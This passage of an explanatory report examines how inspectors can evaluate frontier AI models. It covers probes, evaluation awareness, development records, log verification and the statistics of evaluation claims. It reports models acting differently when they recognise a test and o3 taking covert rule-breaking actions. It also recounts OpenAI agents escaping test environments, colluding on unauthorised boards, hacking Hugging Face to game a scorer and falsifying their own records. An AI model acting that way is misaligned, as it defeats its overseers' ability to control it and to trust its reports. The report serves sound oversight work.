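However, that figure is the probability of only one exact wording. The model could give the same dangerous advice in thousands of other ways, each improbable on its own, so a low probability for one sentence doesn't make the advice unlikely. If the model reasons before it answers, the probabilities also depend on that reasoning, so she has to average over many samples of it.

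When her virology questions found nothing, the scientist could try fine-tuning the model to look for ability that neither prompts nor probabilities bring out. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied how much fine-tuning adds to testing by prompts. They used eight published methods to make a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, "unlearn" hazardous biology, producing 65 versions with the knowledge suppressed to different degrees. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five methods that alter only the input and six that alter the weights or activations.

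Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best of the five input methods on 64 of the 65 versions. The most successful unlearning method cut the model's score on a multiple-choice biology test from 70% to 26%, about what guessing would give. The best input method raised the score only to 28%, but the best internal method brought it back to 66%. A scientist who used only prompts would have wrongly reported that the knowledge was gone.

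Che and colleagues also tested whether internal methods can predict what prompts that nobody has invented yet might achieve. As a stand-in for such prompts, they used AISI's own attacks, which most of the team could not see. Fine-tuning matched or beat these attacks on 60 of the 65 versions. It therefore gives a cautious estimate of what clever prompting might achieve, though the five exceptions show that it is not a strict upper limit.

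All 65 versions derive from one model with eight billion weights, far smaller than a frontier system, and the team knew that the knowledge had once been in each of them. An inspector doesn't know this about the model she is examining, so she has to distinguish recovered knowledge from newly taught knowledge. Some of the experiment's fine-tuning used general encyclopaedia text, which is a helpful control because any biology that returns after it must already have been in the weights.

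### Reading and changing activations

Fine-tuning can show that a model has certain knowledge, but not how it uses that knowledge. To study its use, a scientist can train a classifier, called a probe, on the model's activations. She collects two sets of inputs that differ in a single respect, such as requests from real users and questions from tests. She runs the model on both sets and records each input's activations at one layer as a list of numbers, h. She then fits weights w and a constant b so that the score w · h + b is high for one set and low for the other. Finally, she tries the probe on inputs she held back.

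Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes on six models could tell test prompts from prompts typical of real use, with an AUROC above 0.7 at each model's best layer.

A probe finds any difference between the two sets, including ones the scientist didn't intend. If the test questions are tidier than the users' messages, the probe may have learned to detect tidiness. Choosing the best of many layers after seeing the results also inflates the probe's score. Even without these problems, a probe shows only that the information is present in the model, which may not use it.

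A scientist can test whether an internal state affects a model's behaviour by changing the model's activations. One common method is to subtract the average activations for real requests from the average for test questions, which gives a direction, v. While the model works on a new task, the scientist replaces the activations, h, with h − αv, where α sets the strength of the change, and compares the model's behaviour with and without it. If this change shifts the behaviour and random changes of the same size do not, she has evidence that the internal state helps cause the behaviour.

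Adjusting a model's activations has worked as a way to reveal hidden behaviour when researchers already knew what the behaviour was. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently whenever it recognised a test. By adjusting its activations, they made it behave during a test as it did with real users. An inspector has no known answer to check the result against. A direction in the activations may represent several properties at once, and a strong adjustment can put the model into a state that never occurs in use. Odd behaviour may then come from the adjustment rather than from a hidden disposition.

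### When the model recognises the test

Hua and colleagues built their model to show a problem that affects every behavioural method in this section. A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If that changes how it acts, the results may not apply to its ordinary use.

Current models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a paper with two AISI co-authors, had 12 models sort 746 records of model activity, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading developers did better than its predecessors. But style explains some of what looks like recognition. When the real conversations came from different models, the identity of the model that wrote them accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the answers.

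Test environments can also contain clues about who is running the test. AISI placed an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in an isolated environment on its research platform and took steps to hide where the agent was running. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

A model's ability to recognise tests does harm only if the model uses it. Some models mention unprompted that they might be in a test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned testing so often that the results seemed unreliable.

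The most direct evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test comes from a 2025 project by Apollo Research and OpenAI on o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The researchers edited o3's written reasoning, let it continue, and measured how often it took covert actions, in which it breaks a rule and hides having done so. Apollo Research reports that the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. Anthropic weakened the internal activations linked to evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and some kinds of misconduct became more common.

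Other results complicate this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites 2026 work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that a reasoning model's statements about being tested have little effect on what it does. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test, acting on the recognition and controlling it are abilities that vary independently.

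Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. Astra often pointed out flaws in AISI's simulation and sometimes gave them as its reason for attacking, so it may have behaved worse because the simulation did not seem real. Souly and colleagues made the simulation more convincing after early tests, but they could not say how much of the difference between Astra and the older models this explains. They add that the attacks broke the instructions whether or not the target was real. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes metagaming, in which a model only writes about how someone will grade or monitor it, from oversight gaming, in which it acts on those thoughts in a way that undermines the meaning of the result.

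In May 2026, Apollo Research argued that outside evaluators need white-box access because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that can deceive and recognise a test could look harmless until its release. Reading a model's written reasoning reveals only the recognition it writes down. Anthropic found written recognition in 0.8% of cases with Mythos Preview, while its tools for reading activations found unwritten recognition in 6.5%. Anthropic's newer natural language autoencoders turn activations into written explanations, and 16% of these explanations showed signs of recognition that the model had never expressed. Apollo concludes that outside evaluators need access to activations, raw reasoning, fine-tuning and versions with fewer safeguards. It also recommends that developers who can turn down evaluation awareness for their own tests give outsiders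 the same control.

Nobody yet knows how accurate these internal readings are. Li and colleagues point out that evaluation awareness has no well-defined ground truth, so the 6.5% could include false alarms or miss most of the real cases. A written explanation of an activation may read well and still be wrong. Apollo also claims that training suppresses a signal in the activations less easily than one in the text. This is plausible, but the figures Apollo cites don't test it. Apollo also has an interest in the answer, because its work is evaluating models for developers.

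These doubts are reasons not to clear or condemn a model based on a probe, but they do less to weaken Apollo's argument, because scientists need access to frontier models' activations to find out how reliable probes are on those models. Researchers can also practise on models in which colleagues have hidden something, as AISI did when it compared ten methods for detecting sandbagging. For Astra, the most useful next experiment would be to weaken whatever internal state marks the surroundings as simulated and rerun the ten scenarios that produced 26 attacks in 50 runs. If the attacks became much rarer, and random changes of the same size had no such effect, the simulation would probably explain much of the result.

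## Studying how a model version was built

The proposed experiment on Astra could show that one internal state sets off its attacks, but not how training produced a model that responds to that state by attacking. To explain that, a scientist needs the development record, which is everything a developer keeps about how it made a model version, and access to people who remember details that nobody wrote down.

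### What the record contains

| Part | What it holds | What it could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Text for pre-training; example answers for post-training | Whether the model could have picked up a fact or habit by imitation |
| Code and settings | The programs that ran the training | Whether training worked as its developer intended |
| Tasks and rewards | Reinforcement-learning tasks, scoring rules, and records of the model's attempts (rollouts) | Which conduct earned a high score |
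| Checkpoints | Saved copies of the weights | When a behaviour appeared |
| Internal test results | Scores, transcripts and warnings | What the developer knew, and when |
| Record of changes | Restarts, added datasets, repaired scoring rules | What the developer altered after it saw a problem |
| Staff | Memories and judgement | Why the team chose one remedy over another |

A scientist can explain more by studying the records and interviews together, because any one source alone may support little more than a suspicion. Suppose tests of the checkpoints show that a model began to cheat on coding tasks in the ninth week of training, and the record of changes shows that the team added new tasks in the eighth. The rollouts show that the model could earn full marks by editing a program's tests instead of repairing the program. An engineer then recalls that the team noticed this and decided to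 leave the problem in place.

*We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), by Apollo Research, argues that outsiders should routinely study the post-training part of this record. Apollo, which intends to carry out such assessments itself, divides the work into testing checkpoints, inspecting data and rewards, and reviewing the developer's decisions.

### From a behaviour to its cause

To find when a behaviour first appeared, the scientist runs the same test with the same settings on a series of checkpoints. She should start with evenly spaced checkpoints, then test more of them wherever the rate changes. Repeatedly halving the interval would find the start among forty checkpoints in about six tests, but only if the behaviour never decreased. Apollo Research warns that a tendency may spike partway through post-training and disappear from view before the end, and a search by halves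 could miss the spike. If she compares each of the forty checkpoints with the next at the usual 5% significance threshold, about two of the 39 comparisons will look significant by chance even if nothing changed, so she has to repeat any jump with fresh runs.

A developer that won't give an inspector its checkpoints can run the inspector's tests itself and return the transcripts. Apollo thinks developers could start doing this right away, but considers direct access more useful because the evaluator can follow up on odd results.

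An inspector who finds two neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently can ask for only the training material the developer used between them. For a first trial, Apollo suggests either a narrow slice like this or an old training run whose secrets have lost most of their value. The inspector reads the example answers, the tasks and rewards, and a sample of the rollouts. She also needs to know whether the developer discarded bad attempts, which would have taught the model nothing, or gave them low scores, which would have taught it to avoid that conduct.

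The remedy depends on what the inspector finds. The developer can remove a faulty dataset that taught the behaviour directly, but there may be nothing obvious to remove if hundreds of separate tasks each rewarded the behaviour a little. Apollo worries that a developer's own staff will face pressure to conclude that a failure was easy to diagnose and fix, which is a good reason to have someone else investigate.

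Timing alone can't establish a cause, because developers often change several things between two checkpoints. The scientist can test whether particular tasks caused the change by training copies of a small model with and without them, keeping everything else the same and repeating the test with different random starting points. If only the copies trained on the tasks learn to cheat, the tasks can cause cheating. If none of the copies cheat, that is weaker evidence against the tasks, because a small model may not be capable enough to find the trick. It would be more convincing, but much more expensive, to go back to the real checkpoint from just before the change and repeat that stretch of training without the tasks.

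Staff can explain choices that the files only list. In what Apollo calls a process review, the developer documents what it saw each time it restarted training or added a dataset, and what it did in response. Apollo worries about the combined effect of many repairs. A team might see alarming passages in a model's reasoning, add training examples with nicer reasoning, and do this ten times. Each repair could be sensible, yet together they might teach the model to write reassuring reasoning without changing what it does. Apollo concedes that nobody yet knows how much of this is acceptable. An interviewer can question the people involved separately, then compare their accounts with the record. The interviewer should treat those accounts as leads to check, since staff work for the company under inspection and may misremember.

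### When OpenAI graded the reasoning by accident

In 2026 Carroll and colleagues at OpenAI disclosed that the company had accidentally graded some models' written reasoning during reinforcement learning. Developers generally try to score only a model's actions and answers. If they also score the reasoning, a model that writes down its plan to cheat may score worse than one that cheats without mentioning it, and training then favours concealment. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, had warned that the evidence from written reasoning may be fragile under different training procedures.

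An outsider could not have learned of the error from the models' outputs, because harmless-looking reasoning can also come from a model that training has taught to leave out the alarming parts. An inspector with the code could check whether the scoring program's input included the reasoning, count the affected attempts and see at which stage of training they occurred.

OpenAI also investigated whether the error had made the models' reasoning less useful for monitoring, and concluded that a substantial effect was unlikely. The AI safety non-profit Redwood Research assessed that conclusion in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern that the error would otherwise have caused. This is one person's view of evidence that OpenAI gathered about its own models. A government scientist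 with access to the affected checkpoints and comparable unaffected ones could repeat the comparison.

Anthropic has made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function while the company was training Claude Mythos. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed the reasoning in a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's attempts, concentrated near the end of training. Because the developers overlooked such errors, an inspector can't rely on asking them whether they grade reasoning and has to check the code and the rollouts.

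### Whether testing the final checkpoint comes too late

Most outside testing happens shortly before release, on a finished or nearly finished model. METR objected in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that such testing does nothing to catch a model misbehaving during training or while the company uses it internally. An AI agent inside a company could sabotage research or copy its own weights to outside machines before any outside tester saw it.

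Apollo objects that evidence of scheming may disappear by the time a model is finished. Scheming means that a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend while hiding its intentions or abilities. A finished model could escape detection if it misbehaved only when nobody could catch it and its reasoning had become too obscure to interpret. Evaluators might still detect the scheming in an earlier checkpoint that was less skilled at hiding it. Apollo says it is very uncertain but thinks scheming is probably substantially easier to detect during training. It also accepts that scheming could be undetectable from the start, in which case testing checkpoints would help no more than testing the finished model. AISI has described a more sophisticated approach than a single test, in which evaluators would test again whenever a model exceeded the previous best performance, including during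 training.

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, tests both objections. In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke out of the environments meant to contain them and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident primarily to an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. A test scheduled before release would therefore never have taken place for that prototype. The incident comes close to directly confirming METR's argument.

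It supports Apollo's argument less directly, because the agents were mostly open in their reasoning about what they were doing. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, reports that OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, by the company's own account. Anyone reading the rollouts in May could have seen models that were supposed to work alone talking to one another.

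On 4 July the agents' heavy use of an internal software store caused an outage. OpenAI began a security investigation and paused some evaluations. It replaced the store with a fresh copy two days later and approved a restart on 7 July, but some agents were exchanging messages again by the following afternoon. The incident supports looking at models earlier, but it also suggests that a warning is of limited use unless someone finds out why the behaviour occurs before work resumes.

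A conventional test of an intermediate checkpoint might not have revealed the problem either. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside evaluators have typically tested checkpoints through a remote interface, so they learn little about how models interact with the systems in which developers build and use them. In July, tens of thousands of agents were running at once and could reach the same store, whereas a single agent in a properly sealed test would have had no other agents to write to.

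### The investigation at OpenAI

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine how the agents had behaved. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), their analysis is 91 pages long, while OpenAI's own report, which covers a longer period, is 37. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was under contract to METR. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free computing on OpenAI's models. This was an early embedded assessment, done on OpenAI's premises.

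The plan was for two days on site at the end of July. OpenAI invited the team back on 5–6 August and again on 15–16 August, for a total of six days. The extra visits changed what the team could conclude. At first it had about 80 transcripts, each recording what one agent wrote and did, and about 150,000 entries from the message board. By the end it had about 1,300 transcripts with the raw reasoning and a copy of the board with 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. It had also spoken in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

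The team found out how much was missing from its transcripts by comparing them with the messages on the board. On the second visit, it drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the team could trace only three of these to a transcript it had. OpenAI later traced six of the fifteen and, after a larger test of the same kind, estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. The company then used a simple text search to select 1,196 transcripts for the team, some of which it already had. This time the team found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and the probable author of six more. METR estimates that the final set captured a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

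The team used this material to reconstruct what happened. OpenAI had set the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use one particular software flaw to obtain a hidden string called a flag. The test's designers estimate that in 30–40% of the target programs, the flag can't be obtained through the intended flaw. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave notes for one another in the software store. About 1,200 agents eventually joined in, sending more than 70,000 messages and files.

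Within hours the agents had worked out how the test generates its flags. Submitting those flags would have earned full marks, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained them. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify any that cheated. Hundreds of them then spent days trying to defeat this check, which did not exist. They broke into Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn how the scorer worked. About 700 agents took part in the attack, although they recognised in their reasoning that it was out of scope.

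This explanation is much better than "the model wanted to cheat", and the team could have reached it only through the logs. But it remains partly untested, because the investigators could not query the prototype, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. So nobody outside the company could give the same model only solvable tasks, or tell it that the scorer ignored transcripts, and see whether the cheating stopped.

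The investigation also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. This might explain why they accepted assignments from strangers on the board, but the agreed terms did not let the team pursue it. OpenAI also removed from the published text some details of how it had trained and used the prototype. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had called on companies to go further and trace the motives behind serious misbehaviour and how they arose from the conditions of training and deployment.

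Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents searched the collection for twelve kinds of behaviour and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. About 5% of the agents in the incident had also run on Sol. The analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and in one case failed to make clear that a plainly malicious act was malicious. One overlooked a large amount of data for an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Mother Jones quotes Greenblatt describing their output as "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

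METR says that the team could not rule out deliberate deception by its analysis agents, and that the work would have been infeasible in the available time without them. Some of the team's conclusions therefore deserve more trust than others. The message counts and the tracing of messages to transcripts rest on records that someone else could recheck. Statements about the agents' motives depend more on which passages Sol chose and how it summarized them, so they have the greatest need for a second reading by people or an unrelated model.

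### Whether the model and records are the right ones

In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the collection, the agents had also falsified the record of what happened when they ran a command. The cases the team found were small, obvious experiments intended to fool the scorer, and the team saw no successful attempt to rewrite earlier entries. It could not rule out more skilful tampering, which would have been harder to see.

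A developer could also mislead an inspector, deliberately or by mistake. OpenAI stated that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw nothing that contradicted this, but they had no direct access to the company's data systems. An inspector has to confirm that the model she tests is the one customers use, and that the records she reads come from the training run that produced it.

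An inspector can check whether the weights she tested are the same as those on the developer's servers by comparing the files' fingerprints. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 computes the fingerprint, a 256-bit number, from a file of any size. Changing a single weight gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. If the fingerprints match, the weights are identical. Computing them is routine and takes little computation. The comparison doesn't cover the model's standing instructions or filters, so she needs fingerprints of those as well. If the developer compresses the weights before serving them to customers, the fingerprints won't match even if the model behaves almost the same, so she should test the compressed file.

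It is harder for the inspector to know what the servers run. If the developer computes the fingerprint there, she has to trust the developer's report. Some processors can sign a statement of the software they have loaded, which would let her rely on the chip maker instead. Such chips are on sale, but a popular model runs on thousands of them, and she would need assurance about every machine that serves it.

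She can also compare behaviour by sending the same prompts to the public service and the inspected copy, then testing whether the answers follow the same distribution. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) did this for 31 commercial services offering Meta's open Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. A difference shows that something has changed, but not what. Finding no difference proves less, because a finite set of prompts can miss a change.

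Fingerprints can protect the training log too. The developer computes the fingerprint of each entry together with the fingerprint before it:

H<sub>k</sub> = hash(entry<sub>k</sub>, H<sub>k−1</sub>)

Altering an old entry would change every later value, so a developer that gives the agency the latest value each week can't secretly change earlier entries. The technique is well established, but it proves only that nobody has changed the log since the deposit. It would have preserved the falsified entries in OpenAI's transcripts along with the true ones. To catch false entries, an inspector needs a second record made by a separate system, such as the message board in the OpenAI case.

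An inspector can check that the logged data produced the weights by repeating part of the training. She starts from one checkpoint, applies the logged data and settings, and sees whether she gets the next checkpoint. The match won't be exact, because large computing clusters round numbers slightly differently from run to run. She therefore has to allow a margin of error, and a dishonest developer could try to keep the effects of its changes within that margin. Repeating all of the training would cost as much as the original run, so she picks segments at random. If 5% of the segments are false, 60 checks have a less than 5% chance of missing them all. If only one segment in a thousand is false, the chance rises to about 94%, and one segment may be enough to plant a backdoor.

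*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a check that takes less computation. A model predicts data unusually well for a short time after training on it, so a checkpoint should predict the batches logged immediately before it better than comparable text. The methods caught every attack known from earlier research on proofs of how a model was trained, but they were tested on models far smaller than a frontier system. Reinforcement learning is harder to verify because the model generates much of its own training material. An inspector could recompute the weight updates from saved records of the model's attempts (rollouts), but could not exactly replay an attempt that depended on a live website or on other agents.

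All of these checks depend on what the developer saved at the time. A fingerprint computed after the agency asks for a model can't show which weights the developer was running a month earlier, so the deposits have to begin before training starts.

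## What an inspection can establish and what it cannot

Even if the fingerprints match, the log is complete and the scientist has all the access she asked for, she still has to turn her measurements into statements an official can act on. Most of these will take one of four forms: the model can do something, cannot do it, tends to do it, or does it because of some other factor. Each form needs different premises, so evidence that proves one may be nearly useless for another.

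| Conclusion | Premises it needs | Premise that usually fails |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do X | The success was genuine; the test task amounts to X; the inspector knows which version succeeded | The test task amounts to X |
| The model cannot do X | Any model able to do X would pass the test; the inspector drew out the best this one can do | The inspector drew out its best |
| The model tends to do X | The test situations resemble real use; the runs are independent; the model doesn't act differently because it is in a test | The test situations resemble real use |
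| The model does X because of Y | X changes when Y changes; nothing else changed along with Y | Nothing else changed along with Y |

### That a model can do something

One genuine success is enough to prove that a model has an ability, even if it fails on other attempts. "The Last Ones" is AISI's simulation of an attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that they would take people 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the simulation, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

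Success on the simulated network may not carry over to a real one. The simulation has no active defenders and few of the defensive tools that companies use, and the model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems on a network to which it already has access, and said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. An official who shortened this to "the model can break into companies" would overstate the finding by leaving out those conditions.

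It is harder to establish how often the model succeeds. This is usually estimated with a 95% confidence interval, the range of success rates that are plausible given the result. For three successes in ten runs, the interval is roughly 7% to 65%, so the model could fail nearly always or succeed more often than not. If the true rate were below about 7%, three or more successes would happen less than 2.5% of the time, and if it were above about 65%, three or fewer would be just as rare.

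AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports. The interval for the newer result runs from about 26% to 88% and overlaps heavily with the earlier one. If the two versions were equally good, nine successes scattered at random over twenty runs would divide at least as unevenly as three and six about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided p = 0.37). These runs alone are therefore not enough to show that the two versions differ in ability.

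Even if the true success rates were 30% and 60%, ten runs of each version would show a statistically significant difference only about one time in eight. About 50 runs of each would raise the chance to roughly 80%. AISI allowed each run up to 100 million tokens, so the larger experiment could use up to ten billion tokens. It would probably show whether the newer checkpoint is better at The Last Ones, and give a rough idea of how much better. It would not show whether the checkpoint is better at attacking networks in general, because all 100 runs would be on the same network, and AISI had only two networks.

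Counting the steps completed in each run is an easier improvement. The earlier checkpoint completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. These averages include partial progress in runs that would otherwise count only as failures. But the steps are not equally hard, so six extra steps may reflect a large or small gain in skill.

Results also depend on which version of a model is tested. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, matching the score of the earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint and half that of the newer one. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* identifies an early and an April version of Mythos Preview, and tests of the weaker one distorted some comparisons between the models.

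### That it cannot

AISI's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", ends in an attack on operational technology, the computers that control industrial machinery. The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview failed to complete the simulation. AISI warned that this did not necessarily show that the model was unable to attack industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the office part of the network. The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

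The argument that a model cannot do X has two premises. The first is that a model able to do X would have passed the test, and the second is that this model did not pass. The test record supports the second, so nearly all the doubt concerns the first. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) identify three assumptions behind such conclusions about an existing model and say that evaluators should state and justify each one.

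One assumption is comprehensive threat modelling, meaning that the evaluators have considered every route by which the model could cause serious harm. Another is the validity of proxy tasks. Evaluators can't let a model attack a real power station, so they use a stand-in, and a failure on the stand-in is reassuring only if every model capable of the real attack would pass it. Cooling Tower did not meet that condition, because a model highly skilled at sabotaging machinery could still fail to get through the office network. The remaining assumption is adequate elicitation, meaning that the evaluators have drawn out everything relevant the model can do.

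Elicitation is usually the weakest of the three. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so a higher limit would probably have produced better results. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model can also fail because the task is ambiguous or the software that runs the test is broken. With deeper access, an inspector can read the full record of a run and fine-tune the model, and so rule out more of these explanations.

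A scientist can put a rough number on what a negative result is worth. Let m be the chance that her tests would miss the ability in a model that has it. If she thought beforehand that the model was as likely to have the ability as not, then after a failed test the probability that it has it is

P(able | failed) = m / (1 + m)

The probability falls only from one half to one third if m is 50%, but to just under 5% if m is 5%. She can estimate m by trying her methods on models that she knows have a hidden ability, although hidden abilities may be easier to find in those models than in the frontier model she is inspecting. In the unlearning experiment by Che and colleagues, prompts often missed the hidden ability, and fine-tuning missed it much less often.

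Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators may be able to justify their threat modelling when the concern is misuse by people. Evaluators would have to be confident, and right, that they can find every route to harm that malicious people could find, which is difficult when those people have a lot of money and skill. It is harder still when the model itself might discover a route that no evaluator has imagined. Predictions about future models rest on seven assumptions, including that a lesser, detectable ability always appears before a dangerous one, and that the gap in training between the two is large enough for a test to catch the first in time.

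Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluators cannot currently justify many of these assumptions well. They want regulators to halt development if tests show unacceptable danger, or if the developer can't adequately justify the assumptions behind reassuring tests. If they are right about the state of the science, the second condition would immediately stop much frontier development. Whether to impose that condition depends on how much risk to accept and who should bear the burden of proof, which a scientific inspection can't decide. But a government can require that assumptions be declared without requiring development to halt. Inspectors who found no ability to assist with biological weapons would then report which routes they considered, why the stand-in tasks should be at least as easy as the real ones, and how hard they tried to elicit the ability.

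### That it tends to

A tendency is a rate, so one example proves very little. Suppose an inspector wants to know how often an AI agent deletes the log of its own actions. She runs it 300 times and it never does. By the same calculation as for the 300 virology problems, n runs without a deletion give a 95% upper bound on the true rate, p, of

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For her 300 runs, the bound is about 1%. To bring it down to one in a million, she would need about 3 million runs without a single deletion.

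A developer might reasonably call a rate of one in a million very safe, but the number of uses matters too. If customers ran the agent 100 million times a day, it would still delete about 100 logs daily at that rate. The 1% bound from her 300 runs would allow up to a million deletions a day.

Both bounds also assume the runs are independent. Test designers often write a few dozen scenarios and repeat each several times, and runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size, n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of runs, k is the number of repeats per scenario, and ρ measures how closely repeats agree. If her 300 runs were 30 scenarios repeated ten times, with ρ at 0.5, they would be equivalent to about 55 independent runs, and the bound would rise from 1% to about 5.5%.

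More runs can fix that problem, but not the assumption that the tests resemble real use. Suppose her scenarios fairly represent 98% of what customers ask the agent to do, and nothing in them resembles the other 2%. The rate in real use is then

p = 0.98 × p<sub>tested</sub> + 0.02 × p<sub>untested</sub>

The inspector knows that the rate is below 1% in the scenarios she tested, but the rate in the untested 2% of use could be anything up to 100%. Her upper bound for all use is therefore about 3%, and it would stay above 2% even if she ran the tested scenarios forever. Spending two more hours finding out what the untested 2% contains could be more useful than two million more runs.

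Real users also don't choose their requests at random. A person who wants the model to misbehave will try one wording after another and tell others what worked. If someone posts a request on a forum, it may go from one in a billion conversations one month to one in a thousand the next. The model can also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to make test results informative beyond the settings tested.

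An inspector can study behavior closer to real use by sampling the developer's logs, with safeguards for users' privacy, and either reading what the model did or replaying the tasks in a sealed environment. OpenAI used replay to simulate its own coding tasks. Sampling logs removes much of the guesswork about what people ask for, but the logs only show past use, and the method works badly for a model that has no users yet.

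Comparisons between models are usually more reliable than estimates of how often a model will do something in real use. If two models face the same imperfect scenarios under the same conditions, many of the flaws affect both. An inspector may not be able to say how often an agent will delete its logs in real use, but may still be able to show that it deletes them much more often than its predecessor on the same tasks.

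### That it does so because of something else

Explaining a model's behaviour requires changing the suspected cause while keeping everything else the same. AISI's experiment on GPT-6 Astra came close to this. Adding one sentence about scope cut complete attacks from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. If the sentence had no effect and the runs were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance far less than once in 10,000 repetitions of the experiment. But the runs came from only ten scenarios and may not be independent, so a stricter test would count each scenario once. If attacks became rarer in all ten, a result that consistent would occur by chance about once in 500 repetitions.

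The experiment therefore supports a causal claim about the instructions. It does not show that Astra attacks because its training rewarded getting around obstacles. Testing that claim would require changing the training. An official needs to know which claim has support, because the first suggests making the instructions clearer and the second suggests changing the training.

Changing only one thing at a time in training is hard, and agents present a similar problem on a smaller scale. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues observe in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that when an agent does better or worse than before, it is difficult to work out which component is responsible. The cause may be the model, the instructions, a new tool, or the software that connects them.

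Sometimes inspectors cannot make the decisive comparison. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack, for example, could not query the prototype. Inspectors can still offer an explanation in their report, but they should describe it as the best reading of the records and name the experiment that would test it.

### What a government report would have to state

Access lets an inspector collect evidence, but a long list of what she saw can be mistaken for that evidence. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, examines how to get useful results from the access that AI companies have promised outside evaluators. In the formula above, access is valuable if it lowers m. If an inspector holds the weights for an afternoon but runs the same prompts she could have sent over the internet, she has much deeper access but does not lower m.

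The principle would rule out sentences in a government report such as "our scientists had full access and found no cause for concern". Each conclusion would need its own observation and a statement of what result would have counted against it. *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reduces the check to three questions: what someone claims about a system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the test to the claim. A description of access tends to leave the third question unanswered.

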